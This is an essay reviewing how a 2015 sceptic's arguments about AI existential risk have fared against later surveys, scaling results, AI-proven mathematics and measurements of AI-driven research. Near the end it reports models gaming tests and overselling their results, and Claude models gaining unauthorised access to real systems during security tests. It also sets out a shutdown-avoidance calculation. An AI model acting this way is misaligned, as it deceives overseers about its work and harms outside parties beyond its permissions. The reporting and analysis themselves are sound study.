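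The number may not mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without describing how it would happen. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but she says people had long reassured the public that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the survey shows this to be untrue. That is a fair answer to van Erven, and it applies directly to Sofge.

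The 2023 survey is now old for a fast-moving field, but researchers still rely on it. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used it as the human benchmark for answers from 241 language models.

### What Sofge's witnesses and targets said later

Bengio changed his mind more than anyone else Sofge interviewed. In January 2016 MIT Technology Review still chose him as the sceptic for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, whose introduction said that people who fear dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand computer science. A passage quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks* shows that even then he thought people should be discussing AI's eventual consequences. In 2023 he signed FLI's call for a pause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names him among the prominent researchers who argue that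 intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. On the podcast ACM ByteCast, he said that he now studies the gap between deep learning and human intelligence to understand what could go wrong with AI.

LeCun has remained doubtful about the danger. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and a co-author argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. A second-hand list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01% and Bengio's at 20%. Sofge advised readers to trust the pioneers of deep learning, but these two now disagree.

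Of the two people Sofge spoke to in January, Selman signed the 2023 call for a pause, and Krakovna became an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

Gates has wavered in his concern about AI. In July 2023 he wrote that its future was neither as grim as some people think nor as rosy as others think. In *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, Henshall (2023) noted that Gates had discussed only present or near risks, and that earlier that year he had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By August 2026 he was much more alarmed. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, and he included control of AI systems among the risks now flashing yellow or red. He also worried about job losses and engineered pandemics, so his fear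 was broader than the one he had expressed on Reddit. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates urged lawmakers to act from January 2027 and predicted that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks.

Sofge's objection that Gates is not an AI researcher still applies. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates claimed that people who understand the technology are "very worried" in private, and that executives keep quiet because they have money to raise. This is hearsay, although Russell had reported in 2015 that senior colleagues were privately taking the problem seriously.

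Many people inside AI companies have since expressed concern publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories were self-selected and may not all be researchers, so we can't infer from the letter what share of the field agrees. But it does show that the concern is no longer confined to outsiders and a few professors.

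### When to start preparing

By 2015 hardly anyone in this argument wanted to stop AI research or thought superintelligence was close. They disagreed about when to prepare for it. Sofge held that there was nothing to guard against until somebody showed that runaway AI was possible in principle. Selman compared studying the question to a physicist calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm, which is pure research for a few people.

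Russell and his co-authors argued in the research document, published through the Future of Life Institute, that a modest investment in safety is justified even if the chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks is "merely non-negligible." Homeowners buy fire insurance on the same reasoning, without proof that their houses will burn.

This is an expected-value argument. A precaution is worth its cost *c* if *p* × *L* × *r* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *r* is the share of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Sofge's rule in effect sets *p* at zero until someone proves otherwise. As an example of how wrong that can be, Russell and his co-authors cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain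 reaction.

The insurance comparison has weaknesses. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody has such figures for superintelligence. Research can also fail, and in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system would need to be made safe, so *r* might have been close to zero. One reader of Alexander's post objected that AI risk resembles "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss can justify any demand. That would be a good argument against spending a fortune on a one-in-a-billion risk, but it is much weaker against a modest research budget for a risk that the typical researcher in 2023 put at 5%.

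Sofge himself compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a planet-destroying black hole. He called the collider fear a "non-story" that had overshadowed the machine's real importance. That fear had a respectable source in the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had discussed such accidents in a 2003 book, according to Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. Physicists investigated the danger without waiting for proof of it. CERN, which built the collider, published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008, before the machine started up in September 2008. The reviewers argued mainly that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth or other astronomical bodies.

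Sofge could call the black hole a non-story because physicists had already done the kind of work he considered premature for AI. AI researchers also have a harder job, since superintelligence has never occurred in nature, so they have no natural cases to check.

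## How have his technical reasons for doubt fared?

Sofge also had technical reasons for thinking that researchers had little to prepare for. Some are in his 2014 Popular Science post on the singularity, and others came from Selman and LeCun. He wrote in 2014 that people who expected machine sentience soon were relying on faith, but that he was not arguing it was impossible. It would therefore be unfair to count every advance since then against him.

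### Missed deadlines

The 2014 post begins with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By Sofge's account, Vinge expected it by 2023, or 2030 at the latest, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it in 2029. Sofge thought they were repeating the mistake of two AI pioneers, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, and in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away.

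Research on forecasting partly supports him. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of their prediction. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from the ones that had already failed. A predicted date therefore deserves little weight, whether it comes from Kurzweil or a professor.

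But these failures are better evidence about forecasters than about machines. Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. Pessimists have been wrong too. The Future of Life Institute research document quotes the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, less than seven years before a probe flew past Venus. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two co-authors studied five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every type need more uncertainty. This applies equally to predictions that advanced AI is far off.

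Repeated failure can also lower the overall chance of success while raising the chance for the next decade. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within a hundred years, with each decade equally likely. The chance for the first decade is 5%. If five decades pass without it, Bayes' rule puts the chance for the remaining five at one in three, and the chance for the next decade at one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. The numbers are invented and other assumptions would give other results, but a list of missed deadlines can't establish much without some view of how the technology is progressing.

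Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without the end of the human era. His later limit and Kurzweil's date are still in the future. Some recent forecasts have greatly underestimated the speed of progress. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but the proof came in November 2026.

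### Scaling

Sofge also complained that believers in the singularity expected processing power alone to produce intelligence. He wrote that the only evidence for this was science fiction. In the January article in Popular Science, Selman gave him a better version of the argument. Selman said that people confuse what a computer could do in principle with what it can do in practice, and that "unlimited resources don't mean an exponential scaling up".

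A program that must find the right combination of *n* yes/no choices, and has no better method than trying them all, may have to try 2^*n* combinations. For 50 choices that is about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take a computer 13 days at a billion combinations per second. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle *m* choices in the same time, where 2^*m* = 1,000 × 2^*n*, so *m* = *n* + log₂ 1,000, or about *n* + 10. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore raises the number of choices from 50 to about 60, and a millionfold increase raises it to about 70.

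If making a system more intelligent were like this, there would be no intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty, and here the difficulty would double with each step. Even if a system put all its growing intelligence into improving itself, that intelligence would grow only roughly as fast as the logarithm of time. This is a serious argument, and much better than Sofge's.

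The weakness of this argument is that computing time grows exponentially for exhaustive search and for the worst cases of some hard problems, but many practical problems have structure that a program can exploit. Selman knew this well, having helped devise search methods in the 1990s that solve many large problems of this yes/no kind. Chess programs can likewise beat the world champion without examining every possible game or playing perfectly.

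Systems that learn are even further from exhaustive search. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system's numerical settings to reduce its errors on examples, and it stops at settings that work well but aren't guaranteed to be the best possible. Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to how good such a system can become. They also apply to human brains, which can still write software and prove theorems. Selman's barriers could rule out superintelligence only if they lay close to the human level, and he gave Sofge no reason to think they did.

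AI companies have since tested this by spending far more on training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing power used to train it rises. Ten times as much computing power cut their measure of error by only about 11%, the kind of diminishing return Selman might have expected.

A small fall in a model's average error could greatly change what it could do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic, which nobody had designed them to do. The version with 175 billion adjustable settings got two-digit additions right almost every time and three-digit additions about 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion settings got about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than a tenth of the three-digit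 ones.

Selman was right that more resources would not by themselves cause an explosion. Sofge was wrong about brute force, which is a large part of how companies built today's systems, along with more data and better algorithms.

Two other arguments in the 2014 post have fared worse. Sofge thought that building superhuman machines depended almost entirely on understanding the human brain, which neuroscientists were far from doing. The developers of language models made a lot of progress without that understanding. He also quoted the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that IBM's quiz-show champion Watson couldn't play chess or drive a car. "We're just building better and better specialized systems," Naam said. That was a fair description of AI in 2014, but by 2026 Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, was writing software and helping to prove theorems.

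### Programming and mathematics

Selman told Sofge that mainstream researchers expected computers to match people at some things, such as recognising speech, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that computers would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and he thought the barriers might be fundamental. Sofge's case against bootstrapping relied on this doubt, because a system that programs itself to superintelligence has to be good at programming.

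Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Volume is a poor measure of greatness, since a great programmer may write less code than a mediocre one, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. But the 90% share suggests that Claude is at least competent, because few software companies would let a bad programmer write that much of their code.

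AI's record in mathematics is clearer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released more than 700 results at once. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given point can differ from the standard estimate.

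The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

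Claude had human help with the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls steering the search, first in an easier area of mathematics and then in one where he might combine two ideas, and says a crucial late suggestion came from Claude. No one can yet read the proof in the usual way. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable.

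Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Whether Alpöge's code contains either matters for the question of creativity, but mathematicians can't yet tell. They are also still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so a person may have solved the problem independently.

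None of this supports the idea of a fundamental barrier. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with a collaborator's help and then explained it terribly would still be a great mathematician. Williams' article offers a better reason for caution, which is that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

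### Self-improvement

Sofge joked that with a bootstrapping AI, a researcher could sit back and "watch the damn thing write itself". Naam had told him that anyone who has written real code knows programs don't work perfectly the first time, let alone improve themselves without limit. In 2026, AI companies and outside groups tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research and got mixed results.

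OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company's use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They were much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI described people as still central to AI development.

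METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also ran a small experiment. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, which suited AI because success was easy to measure. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

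Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its AI progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term loosely, or things may have changed in a few weeks. The October report is the better evidence because it includes measurements.

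The most direct test came from the research group Epoch AI, which asked whether a model could invent a training method by itself. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, with no internet access, to find a new way of improving an already trained system (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

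GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until luck made the results look better, and their write-ups oversold what they had done. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still fell short of it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as having them. This is only one task, but it is closer to what Sofge meant by bootstrapping than any count of lines of code.

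AI can score impressively on tasks while overall progress remains modest. If AI agents did 46% of a laboratory's work instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, the laboratory would work 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. OpenAI's actual speedup should be lower, since its 46% covers only certain tasks that people chose to give to agents, and somebody has to check the results. For an intelligence explosion, AI would also have to take over the remaining, slower work.

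So far, no system has suddenly become exponentially more capable by rewriting itself, and Naam's remark about programming still looks sensible. But Sofge asked whether self-programming was possible in principle, and AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, with people supervising. Owen and Bye judge that these systems are far from automating all of that work, and that progress has been exceptionally fast.

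### Autonomy

Sofge's Popular Science article on Gates borrowed LeCun's distinction between intelligence and autonomy. Sofge wrote that a search engine finds results faster than any person could, but it won't develop a code of ethics and scold people for their taste in pornography. He also argued that evolution won't give AI systems ambitions by accident, because they don't compete and reproduce as animals do. LeCun later made a similar argument about the survival instinct.

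This argument is good against the evil robots of film but less effective against Bostrom, who had never relied on malice. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, lists answers to about twenty critics and labels each with the points at issue. The label "malevolence confusion" appears repeatedly, including beside his reply to LeCun. Another frequent label, "convergent instrumental goals", refers to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

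Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if it leaves the switch alone and 90% if it disables it. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting paperclips, and it doesn't require the system to fear anything.

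The calculation assumes a system that plans ahead, can foresee its own shutdown and has no goal except finishing the task. A search engine meets none of these conditions. Designers can also try to build systems that count tampering with the switch as a failure. LeCun's distinction therefore holds for many machines, and perhaps for future ones if designers work at it, but Sofge was wrong to think that it holds without that work.

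In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The real proof involved nothing like this. That is weak evidence against him, because a mathematician was directing Claude, and Claude had no means of doing such a thing anyway.

The evidence is stronger for Selman's milder worry, about systems that reach their goals in unforeseen ways. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in a test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the problem as intended. It cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

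More serious cases came to light that summer, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In its September assessment, the company found two main faults: the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

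That is very close to what Selman described and far from rebellion, but it is much worse than his example of the mortgage company's software. Sofge had presented over-eager software as a more sensible worry than superintelligence, but he gave little sense that it could do this much damage.

The incidents were rare, and a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The incidents also don't support the prediction about shutdown, since in some cases the models tried to stop the task. However, this is Anthropic's account of its own products. The company first said in July that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation as too confident. METR has agreed to investigate independently.
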